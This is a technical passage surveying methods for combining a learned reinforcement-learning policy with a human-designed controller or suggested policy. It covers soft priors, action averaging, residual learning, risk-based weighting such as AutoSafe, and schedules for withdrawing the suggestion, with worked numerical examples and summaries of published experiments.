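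An untrained network gives both actions a probability of 0.5, so the combined policy equals the suggestion. The robot therefore takes the right action about once in a hundred tries, with a 37% chance of never taking it in the first hundred. For the combined policy to make the two actions equally likely, the network's logit for the right action must exceed the other's by ln 99, about 4.6, which corresponds to $\pi_L = (0.99, 0.01)$. For the combined policy to give the right action a probability of 99%, the difference must be 9.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9999 in $\pi_L$.

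The learner builds up this lead slowly because it rarely samples the right action. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyses softmax policies with one adjustable logit per action. On average, each logit moves at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. In the example above, with exact average gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, the learner needs about 540 updates to reach even odds. An unadvised learner starts at even odds and needs about 540 updates to reach 99%, so the bad suggestion roughly doubles the time needed. With a suggestion of (0.001, 0.999), reaching even odds would take about 5,000 updates.

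The delay can be much longer with three actions. The suggestion only adds fixed numbers to the logits, so a learner with one logit per action and a uniform start follows the same path as an unadvised learner that starts from $\pi_H$. Results about bad starting policies therefore apply to bad suggestions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards Mei and Osband list as 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The learner came close to the best policy within 100 updates when it started from action probabilities of (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), but needed more than 7,000 when it started from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94).

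Both starts put 94% of the probability on the worst action, but the slow one also makes the second-best action more likely than the best. The second-best action's logit initially grows more than four times as fast as the best action's. The learner therefore settles on the second-best action first, then improves slowly because the best action is rare and only slightly better. A uniform start avoids this. The 2020 paper proves that, from a uniform start, the best action's probability never falls below $1/K$ for $K$ actions, and the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ updates is at most $5K^2/t$. A soft suggestion makes the start non-uniform, so this guarantee no longer applies, but losing it matters only if the suggestion is wrong.

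These calculations assume exact gradients and a separate logit for every action. A real network shares parameters between states, so learning in one state can speed up or slow down the correction in another. Mei and Osband also propose an update that reduces the influence of unsuccessful rare actions. They prove that it avoids the trap near a bad starting policy when parameters are not shared, but they also construct a case with shared parameters where it can get stuck. In their test on handwritten digits with a shared network, it still recovered from bad starting policies faster than the ordinary policy gradient.

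In *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier and colleagues suggest that advice is easier to ignore when it has higher entropy, meaning it spreads probability more evenly. They present this as a belief that their experiments support, and leave the learning dynamics to future work. This rule of thumb is useful, but the ratio between the probabilities of the wrong action and the right one matters more. If the third of three actions is best, the advice (0.48, 0.48, 0.04) is harder to overrule than (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), despite its slightly higher entropy, because it favours a wrong action over the best one by 12 to 1 instead of 4.7 to 1.

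### Zeros and how to soften them

If the human-specified policy assigns an action zero probability, the product is zero whatever the network outputs, so training can never make the robot take that action. The robot therefore never collects evidence that the prohibition was a mistake. For example, if a person wrongly forbids the only square that leads to the charger, the robot will never charge, and nothing in its data will show why.

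Zeros from different sources can also conflict. In a corner of the table, multiplying a rule that forbids north by one that forbids east leaves south and west, as intended. But if one rule requires south and another requires west, every product is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A designer who combines several rules has to decide in advance which takes priority.

One remedy is to keep every probability above zero. *Distributed Bayesian Filtering using Logarithmic Opinion Pool for Dynamic Sensor Networks* (2017) explicitly assumes this, so that no single sensor can rule out an estimate. The approval formula of Griffith and colleagues also keeps probabilities above zero as long as the estimated consistency $C$ of the feedback is strictly between 0 and 1. If $C = 1$, a single mistaken "wrong" label would permanently rule out an action.

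A designer can soften an existing suggestion by adding a constant $c$ to every entry. The combined policy needs no other change, because the product rule rescales anyway. For a directive among four moves, the results are:

| Constant $c$ | Suggested move | Each other move | Logit lead needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | impossible |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 2.4 |
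| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.7 |

In *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier and colleagues used $c = 1$ to reuse an old policy after the environment changed. They trained a learner on a grid of five rooms until its policy was almost deterministic, then moved two of the doors. A new learner advised by the old policy plus 1 learned the changed grid much faster than one without advice. A third learner, which continued training from the old policy, had great difficulty adjusting. The calculations above suggest this was because an almost deterministic policy rarely tries other actions. The experiment does not show how much the softening contributed, because Plisnier and colleagues did not test the old policy as advice without the added constant.

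Softening also weakens correct prohibitions. Adding 0.1 to the suggestion (0, 0.5, 0.5) gives (0.1, 0.6, 0.6). With the network from the first example, the combined policy becomes (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), so the robot goes forward one time in five, which is far too often if forward leads over the edge.

A designer can avoid this trade-off by using zeros for some knowledge and soft values for the rest. *SHORE* (Shi and Fey, 2026) does this for a robot that packs boxes into a bin. A geometric rule gives zero probability to placements where the box does not fit or lacks support. For each remaining placement, a trained network estimates the probability that the stack will stay stable, and the program adds the logarithm of this estimate to the policy's logit. Because the estimate can be wrong, the program keeps it at or above one in a million. A placement with this minimum estimate is then as likely to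 be chosen as one with an estimate of 1 if its original logit is 13.8 higher.

On the harder set of boxes, the robot filled 73% of the bin, but 1.03% of its placements failed. An earlier system called GOPT filled 59%, and 0.63% of its placements failed. GOPT differs in other ways, such as having to take the boxes in order, so the soft estimate may not be the cause of the extra failures.

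## Averaging and adding actions in continuous control

When a robot's actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor torques, a designer can still multiply the two policies' probability densities. The program can also average or add the two actions and execute the result.

### Three rules and one worked case

Suppose the table robot's action is a turning rate in radians per second, with left turns positive. In the current state, the network's action $a_L$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_L = 1.0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_L = 0.5$. The person's controller outputs $a_H = -0.2$, a slight right turn.

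The *convex combination* is the weighted average from the first section,

$$a = (1-w)\,a_L + w\,a_H.$$

The suggested action is a constant, so it shifts the bell curve without widening it, while the factor $1-w$ narrows the curve. The executed action has mean $(1-w)\mu_L + w\,a_H$ and standard deviation $(1-w)\sigma_L$. With $w = 0.6$ these are $0.4 - 0.12 = 0.28$ and $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. A larger weight moves the robot towards the suggestion and also reduces its random exploration. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect by raising the weight as risk increases.

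The weighted coin toss from the previous section averages the probabilities instead. It would give the same mean action of 0.28 but a standard deviation of 0.67, because the robot would turn either at exactly −0.2 or somewhere around 1.0.

The product rule needs a spread for the suggestion as well. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, give the controller its own bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma_H$, and multiply the two densities. Each density is an exponential of a quadratic in $a$, so multiplying them adds the quadratics, and the result is another bell curve. Its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ satisfy

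$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_L^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_H^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\mu_L}{\sigma_L^2} + \frac{a_H}{\sigma_H^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma_H = 0.2$, the inverse variances are 4 for the network and 25 for the controller, or 29 in total. The mean is $(4 \times 1.0 - 25 \times 0.2)/29$, about −0.03, and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{29}$, about 0.19. The robot goes almost straight because the controller's much smaller variance gives its action more weight.

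The product amounts to a convex combination whose weight depends on the two variances, $w = \sigma_L^2/(\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_H^2)$, which is 0.86 here. If the program draws one action from each bell curve and averages them with this weight, the result has the same mean and variance as the product.

The *residual* rule simply adds the actions, $a = a_H + a_L$. The network's output now means a correction to the controller instead of a complete action, so to turn at 1.0 the network has to output 1.2. The table applies all three rules to the same numbers:

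| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Convex combination, $w = 0.6$ | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| Product, $\sigma_H = 0.2$ | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Residual | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The residual rule does not reduce the network's randomness and, unless the designer caps the correction, does not limit how far the network can move the action from the suggestion. The convex rule can be written as $a = a_H + (1-w)(a_L - a_H)$, so it scales down every departure from the suggestion.

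### Two safe actions with an unsafe average

Suppose the robot is driving straight at an obstacle that blocks every direction within 15 degrees of its current heading. The network steers 30 degrees right and the controller steers 30 degrees left. Either action would avoid the obstacle, but with $w = 0.5$ the robot drives straight into it. The robot hits the obstacle at any weight between 0.25 and 0.75, so a designer who gradually lowers the weight from 1 to 0 will pass through weights that cause collisions.

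Multiplying the policies' bell curves does not help. If the policies favor equal turns in opposite directions, each with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the product has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.5 degrees, so it favors going straight more strongly than either policy favored turning. The combined variance depends only on the two original variances, so it is the same whether the policies agree or contradict each other.

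With a list of actions, the product rule can avoid this. If the network gives left, straight and right probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, and the suggestion gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the combined policy goes straight only 0.5% of the time. By contrast, the product of the two bell curves is largest in the middle, because each curve has a far lower density in its tail, where the other policy's preferred action lies, than in the middle.

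The average of two safe actions is safe if the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that every action between two safe ones is also safe. This holds beside a straight table edge, since any direction between two that lead away from the edge also leads away from it. Motor limits are usually convex as well, so a convex combination of actions within a machine's range stays within that range, as Cao and colleagues note. But an action within the motor's range can still be unsafe, and an obstacle splits the safe actions into two separate groups, so they no longer form a convex set.

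Rana and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method and suggest representing the combined policy by a mixture of several bell curves. He, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic*, show the benefit for a single learned policy. They used a one-step problem with two separate peaks of reward and a bonus for randomness. At some bonus sizes, the best single bell curve lay between the peaks, while a mixture of two covered both and earned more. On larger benchmarks, the mixtures mostly performed about as well as single bell curves, but did better on some tasks with sparse or unshaped rewards. None of these experiments involved a suggested policy.

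A mixture would let the robot pick left or right instead of the middle. The robot would also have to keep to its choice for a while, because if it chose again ten times a second, it might alternate between sides and still reach the obstacle.

### The supervised actor-critic

Researchers averaged actions before deep learning became common. Rosenstein and Barto (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, combined a learner with a controller that could already complete the task, though inefficiently. The learner had an *actor* that chose actions and a *critic* that estimated the value of each state. The robot executed a weighted average of the actor's and the controller's actions.

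The controller also taught the actor directly. Write $\mu_L$ for the actor's preferred action, $a_L$ for the noisy version it tried, and $\delta$ for the critic's surprise, which is positive when the result was better than expected. With learning rate $\alpha$, the change in the actor's parameters after each step was

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\big[(1-w)\,\delta\,(a_L - \mu_L) + w\,(a_H - \mu_L)\big]\nabla_\theta\,\mu_L.$$

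The first term moves the actor towards attempts that turned out well, and the second makes it imitate the controller. With $\mu_L = 1.0$, $a_L = 1.2$, $a_H = -0.2$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $w = 0.6$, the trial-and-error term is +0.04 and the imitation term is −0.72, so the actor mainly copies the controller. As $w$ falls, the balance shifts towards trial and error. Earlier designs also multiplied the imitation term by $\delta$. Rosenstein and Barto objected that a poor critic could then push the actor away from the controller's action early in training, when the actor most needs to copy it.

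The method was tested on a simulated arm with two joints that had to reach a target posture with as little effort as possible. The controller moved the arm in a straight line at full speed, which took 258 newton-metre-seconds of effort. After 5,000 trials, two example runs required 229 and 228, compared with 216 for the best solution observed. On average over 25 runs, most of the improvement came in the first 400 trials.

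They then trained a real arm with seven joints, in five runs of 120 trials. Effort fell by about 20%, while the average movement time rose slightly, from 4.16 to 4.34 seconds. For the first 10 to 20 trials, however, the arm performed worse than the controller alone. The untrained actor initially output zero velocity everywhere, and a convex combination with zero shrinks the controller's commands (with $w = 0.5$, it halves them), so the arm spent longer holding itself up against gravity. The weight on the controller also fell quickly as the arm revisited familiar states.

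### Control regularization

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same average to deep networks. They aimed to fix a different problem, that two training runs with different random seeds can end with very different policies. They write the weight as

$$w = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularization. The average is the action that minimizes $(a - a_L)^2 + \lambda(a - a_H)^2$, a compromise between staying close to the network and staying close to the controller.

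When an update changes the network's action, the executed action changes by only $1-w$ times as much. For the same gradient and learning rate, the policy variance caused by noisy gradient estimates is therefore multiplied by $(1-w)^2$. At $\lambda = 4$, the weight $w$ is 0.8 and the variance is one twenty-fifth of what it would be without the controller.

The drawback of averaging is bias towards the controller. Suppose the best turning rate is 1.0, the controller outputs −0.2 and $w = 0.8$. If the network learns to output 1.0, the robot executes 0.04. Its error is 0.96, which is $w$ times the controller's error of 1.2. A network trained through the average could compensate by outputting 5.8, but that is beyond the limits of many machines.

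Cheng and colleagues claim a corresponding bound, that the eventual bias is at most $w$ times the distance between the controller and the best policy. They measure both in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. But their proof averages the two probability distributions, while their algorithm averages the actions. In the example above, each of the three policies always takes a single, different action, so the total variation between any two of them is 1. The bias is therefore 1, which exceeds the claimed limit of 0.8. The limit does hold in this example if bias is measured as the distance between actions.

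They also prove a stability result, for a controller designed by a method called $\mathcal{H}^\infty$ control to tolerate the worst disturbance. The idea is to treat the network's departures from the controller as one more disturbance. The proof has these requirements:

- A simplified linear model of the machine is available, and the controller stabilizes the machine throughout some region around a target state.
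- Within that region, the error of the linear model is at most $C_D$.
- The network's action never differs from the controller's by more than $C_\pi$.

The machine then approaches, and stays in, a set of states $s$ around the target with

$$\|s\| \le \frac{2}{m}\Big(\|P\|\,C_D + (1-w)\,\|PB\|\,C_\pi\Big),$$

provided that this set lies inside the region. Here $m$ measures the controller's robustness, $P$ is a matrix from its design, and $B$ describes how actions affect the machine. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.8 cuts the network's term to a fifth but leaves the model-error term unchanged. Strictly, the proof's argument confines the machine to an ellipsoid that encloses this set and can be larger. The result also concerns only distance from a target state, so it keeps a pole upright but does not keep a car away from other traffic.

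The experiments covered three tasks and mainly used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm. In cart-pole, Cheng and colleagues designed the controller from a model whose masses and lengths were wrong by about 60%. With six runs per setting, the best fixed $\lambda$ was about 4. Smaller values gave high variance and poor rewards, while larger values reduced the variance further but limited the reward. The pole and cart also stayed closer to the target as $\lambda$ rose, as the stability result predicts.

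In the second task, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in 10-second episodes cut from recordings from an 8-mile stretch of public road. The reward penalized fuel use and close approaches. The crude controller could only accelerate at 2.5, brake at 5 or do nothing, but combining it with DDPG worked better than using either alone. The best setting was $\lambda \approx 5$, or $w \approx 0.83$. In a racing simulator, a weight that varied with the critic's prediction error gave the best lap times.

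PPO showed the same pattern in the first two tasks. There are no PPO results for racing, because PPO without a controller never completed a lap. Cheng and colleagues also tried including the penalty for departing from the controller in the training objective, and pretraining the network to imitate the controller. In cart-pole, both had high variance and gave lower rewards than averaging the actions.

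At the best fixed settings, the controller still supplied about four-fifths of the executed action after training. The combined policy succeeded, but these results do not show that the network could have driven the car or balanced the pole alone.

### Controller fusion

A fixed weight gives the controller as much influence in states where the network performs well as in states absent from its training data. Bayesian controller fusion, from Rana and colleagues, uses the product rule to vary this influence. This requires a $\sigma_L$ that measures the network's uncertainty due to limited training. The spread of an ordinary learned policy measures how much it explores, and can be small in an unfamiliar state even when the policy's action is wrong.

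Rana and colleagues therefore trained ten networks with the off-policy algorithm SAC, each from a different random start. They combine the networks' ten bell curves into one, whose variance includes the disagreement between the networks. Suppose each of the ten curves has a standard deviation of 0.1. If their means all equal 1.0, $\sigma_L$ is 0.1. If half the means are 0.5 and half are 1.5, $\sigma_L$ rises to about 0.51, and the controller gains influence.

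For the controller's $\sigma_H$, they simulate how sensor noise would change its output, and set a minimum so that the controller never completely overrides the network. In practice, this hand-picked minimum usually determined the result. The method therefore replaces the choice of $w$ with a choice of $\sigma_H$ that can be just as hard to get right. In a navigation task with velocities between −1 and 1, values from 0.5 to 1 worked best, and the network failed to learn with values much smaller or greater than 1.

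Rana and colleagues compared their method with several others, with ten runs of each. The table gives the greatest improvement over the controller's own performance. In the reaching task, an arm had to reach a point while staying in postures from which it could easily move in any direction.

| Method | Navigation | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian controller fusion | 116% | 282% |
| Earlier version with a fixed schedule | 109% | 229% |
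| Residual learning | 95% | 110% |
| Control regularization | 42% | failed to learn |

The training curves for controller fusion show how the networks perform without the controller. The poor result for control regularization is hard to compare with the results of Cheng and colleagues, because they tested it on different tasks and with other learning algorithms. Rana and colleagues suggest that control regularization failed because the controller generated too much of the data, which left the network's value estimates unreliable for the network's own actions.

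The combination also worked on real robots without further training. With it, a wheeled robot crossed an office on two routes in 135 and 117 seconds. With the controller alone, the robot oscillated between obstacles and took 274 and 277 seconds. It crashed on both routes with the networks alone. A robot arm reached its targets 98.2% of the time with either the combination or the controller, and 78.6% with the networks alone. The combination kept the arm in better postures than the controller did.

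The formula can give the controller too little influence at the start of training, when the networks are least reliable. The ten untrained networks all output values close to zero, so their outputs are sometimes similar, and the formula treats this similarity as low uncertainty. Rana and colleagues report that the outputs began to differ after a few updates.

### Learning a correction

Residual learning avoids the problem that Rosenstein and Barto had with their untrained actor. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) initialize the last layer of the network to zero, so the robot's first actions are exactly the controller's, apart from any exploration noise. The network outputs a correction $a_L$, which is added to the controller's action $a_H$, and the controller becomes part of the environment in which the network is trained. Any algorithm for continuous actions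 can learn in this modified environment. Training needs no gradient through the controller, so the controller can be a planner or a set of rules.

They tested this on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. In five of them, the controller was written by hand and had a known flaw:

| Task and flaw | Controller alone | With learned correction | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block; coarse planning | 50% | 100% | 100% |
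| Push a slippery block; wrong friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick and place; controller overshoots | 50% | 100% | 100%, with about 10 times the data |
| Drag a block with a hook; noisy sensors | 15% | 80% | negligible |
| Drag varied objects over bumps | 55% | just under 80% | negligible |

The figures are approximate success rates. To find out why the method worked, Silver and colleagues also trained a network to choose complete actions, using the controller only to take some of the exploratory steps. This generally did better than learning from scratch and worse than learning a correction. Better exploration therefore explains only part of the gain, and the rest probably comes from the good starting point and from corrections being easier to learn than complete actions.

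Performance can drop even after a good start. An untrained critic can produce bad updates to the network, so Silver and colleagues first trained the critic while holding the policy fixed. Success rates still dipped early in training before recovering. On a real robot, such a dip could mean accidents that the controller alone would have avoided.

Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) developed the same idea independently in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* and trained a real robot to assemble blocks. A standard feedback controller handled the predictable motion, and the network learned to deal with friction and contact, which are hard to model. Rana and colleagues suspect that corrections work less well when the controller is far from optimal, as in their reaching task. The obstacle example suggests one reason. If the controller steers left and the better route is on the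 right, a network whose corrections start at zero and change gradually has to pass through corrections that cause a collision.

Later work extends the idea to other kinds of suggested policy. *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) applies it to precise assembly, using a low-frequency base policy and a network that corrects the motion at every control step. *Residual MPC* (2025) adds a learned correction to a walking robot's model-predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the robot.

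If the suggested policy is random, the same correction can lead to different executed actions in the same state. For example, if the network outputs a correction of 0.3 on two visits to a state, and the suggestion is −0.2 on the first visit and 0.4 on the second, the robot executes 0.1 and then 0.7. A critic that receives the correction but not the suggestion has to attribute both outcomes to the same correction. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) solves this for off-policy learning by training the critic on the executed action, $a_H + a_L$. When a live person supplies the suggestion, the network can also take that person's action as an input when computing the correction, as in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020).

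## Setting the weight of the suggestion and withdrawing it

If $w$ stays constant throughout training, the suggestion influences a competent network as much as an untrained one. A designer can instead vary $w$ with how close the system is to danger or how far training has progressed, or set it using rules or a learned function of the state. If $w$ falls to zero, the network may not perform well without the suggestion.

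### Weighting by risk

AutoSafe, the method of Cao and colleagues, averages the actions of a network and a safe controller, and raises $w$ as the system approaches an unsafe state. It needs a monitor that measures the remaining safety margin. In cart-pole, the state $s$ lists how far the cart and pole are from standing still and upright at the centre of the track, and the monitor computes

$$\Delta(s) = 1 - s^\top P s.$$

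The margin is 1 at the centre of an oval region of states and falls to 0 at its boundary. Before training, an optimization on a simplified linear model of the machine finds the matrix $P$ and the controller together. The optimization makes the region as large as the limits on cart, pole and motor allow, while ensuring that the controller can bring the model back from anywhere inside it. If the margin depended only on the distance $x$ from the centre and the limit were 50 centimetres, it would be $1-(x/50)^2$, which is 0.75 at 25 centimetres and 0.19 at 45.

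Cao and colleagues derive the smallest sufficient weight for a monitor that can also score actions. They subtract the required minimum from the margin, so that an action is safe if its margin is zero or more. The formula uses these quantities:

- $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the margin over the actions that the network might sample in the current state.
- $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ is the margin of the controller's action.
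- $\beta$ is the required buffer, in standard deviations. If margins follow a bell curve, $\beta = 1.645$ allows a 5% chance of an unsafe action.

The derivation assumes that the margin changes linearly between the network's action and the controller's. The executed action then has a mean margin of $(1-w)\mu + w\,\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ with a standard deviation of $(1-w)\sigma$. Requiring the mean to be at least $\beta$ standard deviations above zero gives

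$$(1-w)(\mu - \beta\sigma) + w\,\Delta_{\text{safe}} \ge 0.$$

If $\mu \ge \beta\sigma$, this holds at $w = 0$ and the network needs no help. Otherwise, solving for $w$ gives

$$w^* = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\beta\sigma - \mu}{\Delta_{\text{safe}} - \mu + \beta\sigma}\right),$$

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The numerator is the network's shortfall in safety, and the denominator is the improvement available from switching entirely to the controller.

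Suppose $\beta = 1.645$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\Delta_{\text{safe}} = 0.5$. With $\mu = 0.1$, the network alone would choose an unsafe action 16% of the time, and $w^* = 0.0645/0.5645$, about 0.11. With $\mu = -0.1$, the network alone would choose an unsafe action 84% of the time, and $w^* = 0.2645/0.7645$, about 0.35. Both weights reduce the risk of an unsafe action to 5%. With $\mu = 0.2$, the weight is zero.

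The linear assumption fails when an obstacle lies between two safe actions. Suppose the obstacle blocks every direction within 15 degrees of straight ahead, the network steers 16 degrees right with a standard deviation of 2, and the controller steers 30 degrees left. If the margin is the number of degrees by which an action clears the obstacle, then $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\Delta_{\text{safe}} = 15$, and the formula gives $w^* = 0.13$. The executed action averages about 10 degrees right, and the chance of a collision rises from 31% to more than 99%. Cao and colleagues show that a larger buffer is enough when the departure from linearity is small, which it is not here.

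AutoSafe uses $w^*$ only as a guide, because estimates of $\sigma$ during training can be unreliable. It sets the actual weight with a curve of similar shape,

$$w = \frac{e^{\,p(1-\tilde\Delta)} - 1}{e^{\,p} - 1},$$

where $\tilde\Delta$ is the margin of the current state, scaled to run from 1 (clearly safe) to 0 (the boundary). The sharpness $p$ determines how late the controller steps in:

| Sharpness $p$ | $w$ at margin 0.5 | at 0.3 | at 0.1 | at 0 |
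|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 25 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.08 | 1 |

For each state, the network outputs a value of $p$ between 1 and 25, which training adjusts along with the action to raise the return. Training therefore favors a higher $p$ wherever the controller lowers the return. At $p = 25$, the controller has less than half the influence until the margin falls below 0.03, so the transition is almost a hard switch. The learned part of the weight smooths the transition, but protection at the boundary depends on the controller taking over completely there.

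### AutoSafe's results

In simulated cart-pole, the cart had to stay within half a metre of the centre and the pole within 45 degrees of vertical. Cao and colleagues trained each method for 200,000 steps with five random seeds, using SAC for AutoSafe. The table gives average returns and training violations:

| Method | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without a controller | 479 | 74 |
| Hard switch to the controller at the boundary | 385 | 0 |
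| Filter that makes the smallest correction to unsafe actions | 448 | 44 |
| AdaLam, a weight adjusted for performance | 474 | 40 |
| Learned correction to the controller | 478 | 16 |
| Penalty in the reward for nearing the boundary | 475 | 19 |
| Constrained optimization | 475 | 99 |
| AutoSafe | 478 | 0 |

The controller alone scored 304. AutoSafe matched the return of unrestricted learning with no violations. The hard switch was equally safe, but its return varied much more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 128 against AutoSafe's 2.5. AdaLam averaged 40 violations with a standard deviation of 89, which implies that one run had about 200 and the other four had none. Cao and colleagues found the correction filter sensitive to tuning but did not tune it extensively, so it may have done worse than it could have.

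To study hard switching, they moved the cart's target away from the centre, where the controller tries to hold the cart. With targets 0.1 and 0.2 metres away, the hard switch kept intervening at a steady rate after about 20,000 steps, while the critic's errors grew quickly. Their explanation is that during a takeover the executed action does not depend on the network, so the network learns little about avoiding the next one. With AutoSafe, $w$ kept falling, and $p$ rose more when the target was further from the centre.

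The advantage was larger for a simulated quadrotor, where AutoSafe scored 741 with no violations and the hard switch scored 18 with 50 violations. However, these results use a required minimum margin of 0.5. With a minimum of zero, AutoSafe averaged one violation per run on both the quadrotor and a four-legged robot. Raising the minimum from zero to 0.5 reduced the four-legged robot's return from 3,485 to 2,015. In a fourth task, blood glucose control, the hard switch did slightly better than AutoSafe, and neither had any violations.

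Cao and colleagues also trained on a physical cart-pole in three runs. A Raspberry Pi chose 50 actions a second while a separate workstation updated the network. They report that the machine operated safely, that performance improved and that $w$ fell over time, but they name no other method tested on the hardware.

### Weights from rules or a learned function

A monitor like AutoSafe's requires a model of the machine. BlendRL, the Atari system of Shindo and colleagues, instead uses rules to decide how much to weight its neural and logic policies in each state. The combined policy is the weighted average of their probabilities, with weight $w$ on the logic policy.

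In Kangaroo, three of the blending rules after training were:

- 0.78: favour the network if a monkey is close.
- 0.51: favour the network if a coconut is close.
- 0.11: favour the logic policy if nothing is around the player.

These rules work like the action rules described earlier, except that their weighted truth scores set $w$. PPO trains their weights together with both policies.

When a coconut approaches, BlendRL lowers $w$ because its logic rules describe how to find a ladder, not how to dodge. AutoSafe instead raises $w$ near danger because its suggestion comes from a controller designed for recovery. A designer therefore has to know both where the risk is high and where the suggestion is better than the network.

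The blending function can also be a neural network that reads the screen, which spares the designer from stating when each policy should act. Shindo and colleagues found that rule-based blending performed better in Kangaroo and Seaquest. In either version, training could push $w$ to 0 or 1 everywhere and leave one policy unused. To discourage this, they add a bonus proportional to

$$-w\log w - (1-w)\log(1-w).$$

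The expression is 0.69 when $w = 0.5$, 0.33 when $w$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when either policy has full control. The bonus therefore discourages withdrawing the suggestion completely.

The next table gives scores as a percentage of human performance. DQN is a value-learning network, and NUDGE is an earlier system that acts on logic rules alone.

| Game | PPO | DQN | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
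| Kangaroo | 26 | 98 | 112 | 474 |
| Seaquest | 15 | 61 | −4 | 95 |
| Donkey Kong | 28 | 4 | 2 | 48 |

Shindo and colleagues deliberately left useful facts out of the language model's instructions, such as the player's ability to punch monkeys in Kangaroo and jump over barrels in Donkey Kong, so the network had to learn these skills itself. In Seaquest, the logic policy supplied the behaviour of surfacing for oxygen. PPO alone learned to shoot sharks but never learned to surface, because the player loses points for surfacing without a rescued diver.

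In versions of the three games without enemies or barrels, the trained PPO agents scored zero, while the trained BlendRL agents averaged returns of 187, 113 and 263, with standard deviations of more than 100. Since the blending rules favour the logic policy when no enemy is near, BlendRL's scores probably reflect the rules more than the network.

In Seaquest, control shifted from the logic policy to the network during training. Shindo and colleagues attribute this to the game, in which better players reach stages with more enemies. The average $w$ can therefore fall even if the weight in each state stays the same, so a falling average does not show that the network has learned to act well without the suggestion in states where it previously relied on it.

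### Lowering the weight during training

A schedule lowers $w$ over time in every state. *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (Zhang, Balkcom and Li, 2019) starts with $w$ near 1 and reduces it by a few percent each time the combined policy reaches a target score. The paper reports that each reduction can disrupt a policy that was working well.

The table robot from the previous section shows why. The controller's action is $a_H = -0.2$, the network's average action is 1.0, and with $w = 0.6$ the robot turns at 0.28. Suppose 0.28 is the best turning rate, and the network outputs 1.0 only to offset the controller's pull to the right. If the designer cuts $w$ to 0.3, the robot turns at 0.64, and with $w = 0$ it turns at 1.0. To keep the robot turning at 0.28, the network has to output a different action at each weight.

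Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second network, the *pioneer*, in advance for the next weight $w'$. Its action $a_P$ should satisfy

$$(1-w')\,a_P + w'\,a_H = (1-w)\,a_L + w\,a_H,$$

so that the executed action stays the same when the weight changes. In the example, the pioneer has to output 0.49 for $w' = 0.3$ and 0.28 for $w' = 0$. It trains on actions from episodes with high returns. When the weight falls, the pioneer replaces the learner, which then continues to improve by trial and error. As in the method of Rosenstein and Barto, the learner also imitates the controller with a strength proportional to $w$.

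They tested this in a simulated moon landing with DDPG. The suggested policy was another trained network with an average return above 200, the level of a successful landing. They cut $w$ by 6% every four episodes on a fixed schedule, so it was below 1% after 300 episodes. Without the pioneer, the return dropped sharply once $w$ fell below 0.47, then recovered with further training. With the pioneer, the return stayed above 200 on average, though the lander still crashed sometimes. Zhang and colleagues suspect these crashes came from the suggested policy, which also crashed at times when acting alone.

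The quality of the suggested policy limited what the learner achieved. With a weaker suggested policy, which averaged about 100, the combined policy was scoring 130 to 160 after 300 episodes. It crashed 23 times in those episodes, compared with 54 for the suggested policy alone. In a pendulum task where a good policy scores over 950, a learner given a suggested policy that scored 255 did only slightly better than that policy. On a simulated running robot, the suggested policy scored 4,300 and the combined policy eventually reached 4,800.

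These suggested policies were neural networks. In the moon landing, the suggested policy had the same structure as the learned one, so the learner could in principle copy it exactly. A person's rules or a planner may be harder to imitate. All the tests were in simulation, so the crashes during withdrawal did no damage.

A simpler schedule lowers the weight in a straight line. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UniBYD*, used one to train robot hands from recordings of people handling objects. In training epoch $e$, the weight on the recorded action is

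$$w = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{e}{150}\right).$$

At first the simulator executes only the recorded actions, adapted to the robot's hand, while the training reward scores the network's own predictions. By epoch 45, $w$ is 0.7 and the network's mistakes begin to affect the motion. By epoch 105, $w$ is 0.3, so the recorded actions no longer mask most of those mistakes and the network must learn to recover from them. From epoch 150 the network acts alone. The gradual change exposes the network to the results of its own errors before it has full control.

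The final tests used the network alone, with 1,000 simulated trials per task. The table compares success rates for learning from an imitation reward with and without this guidance:

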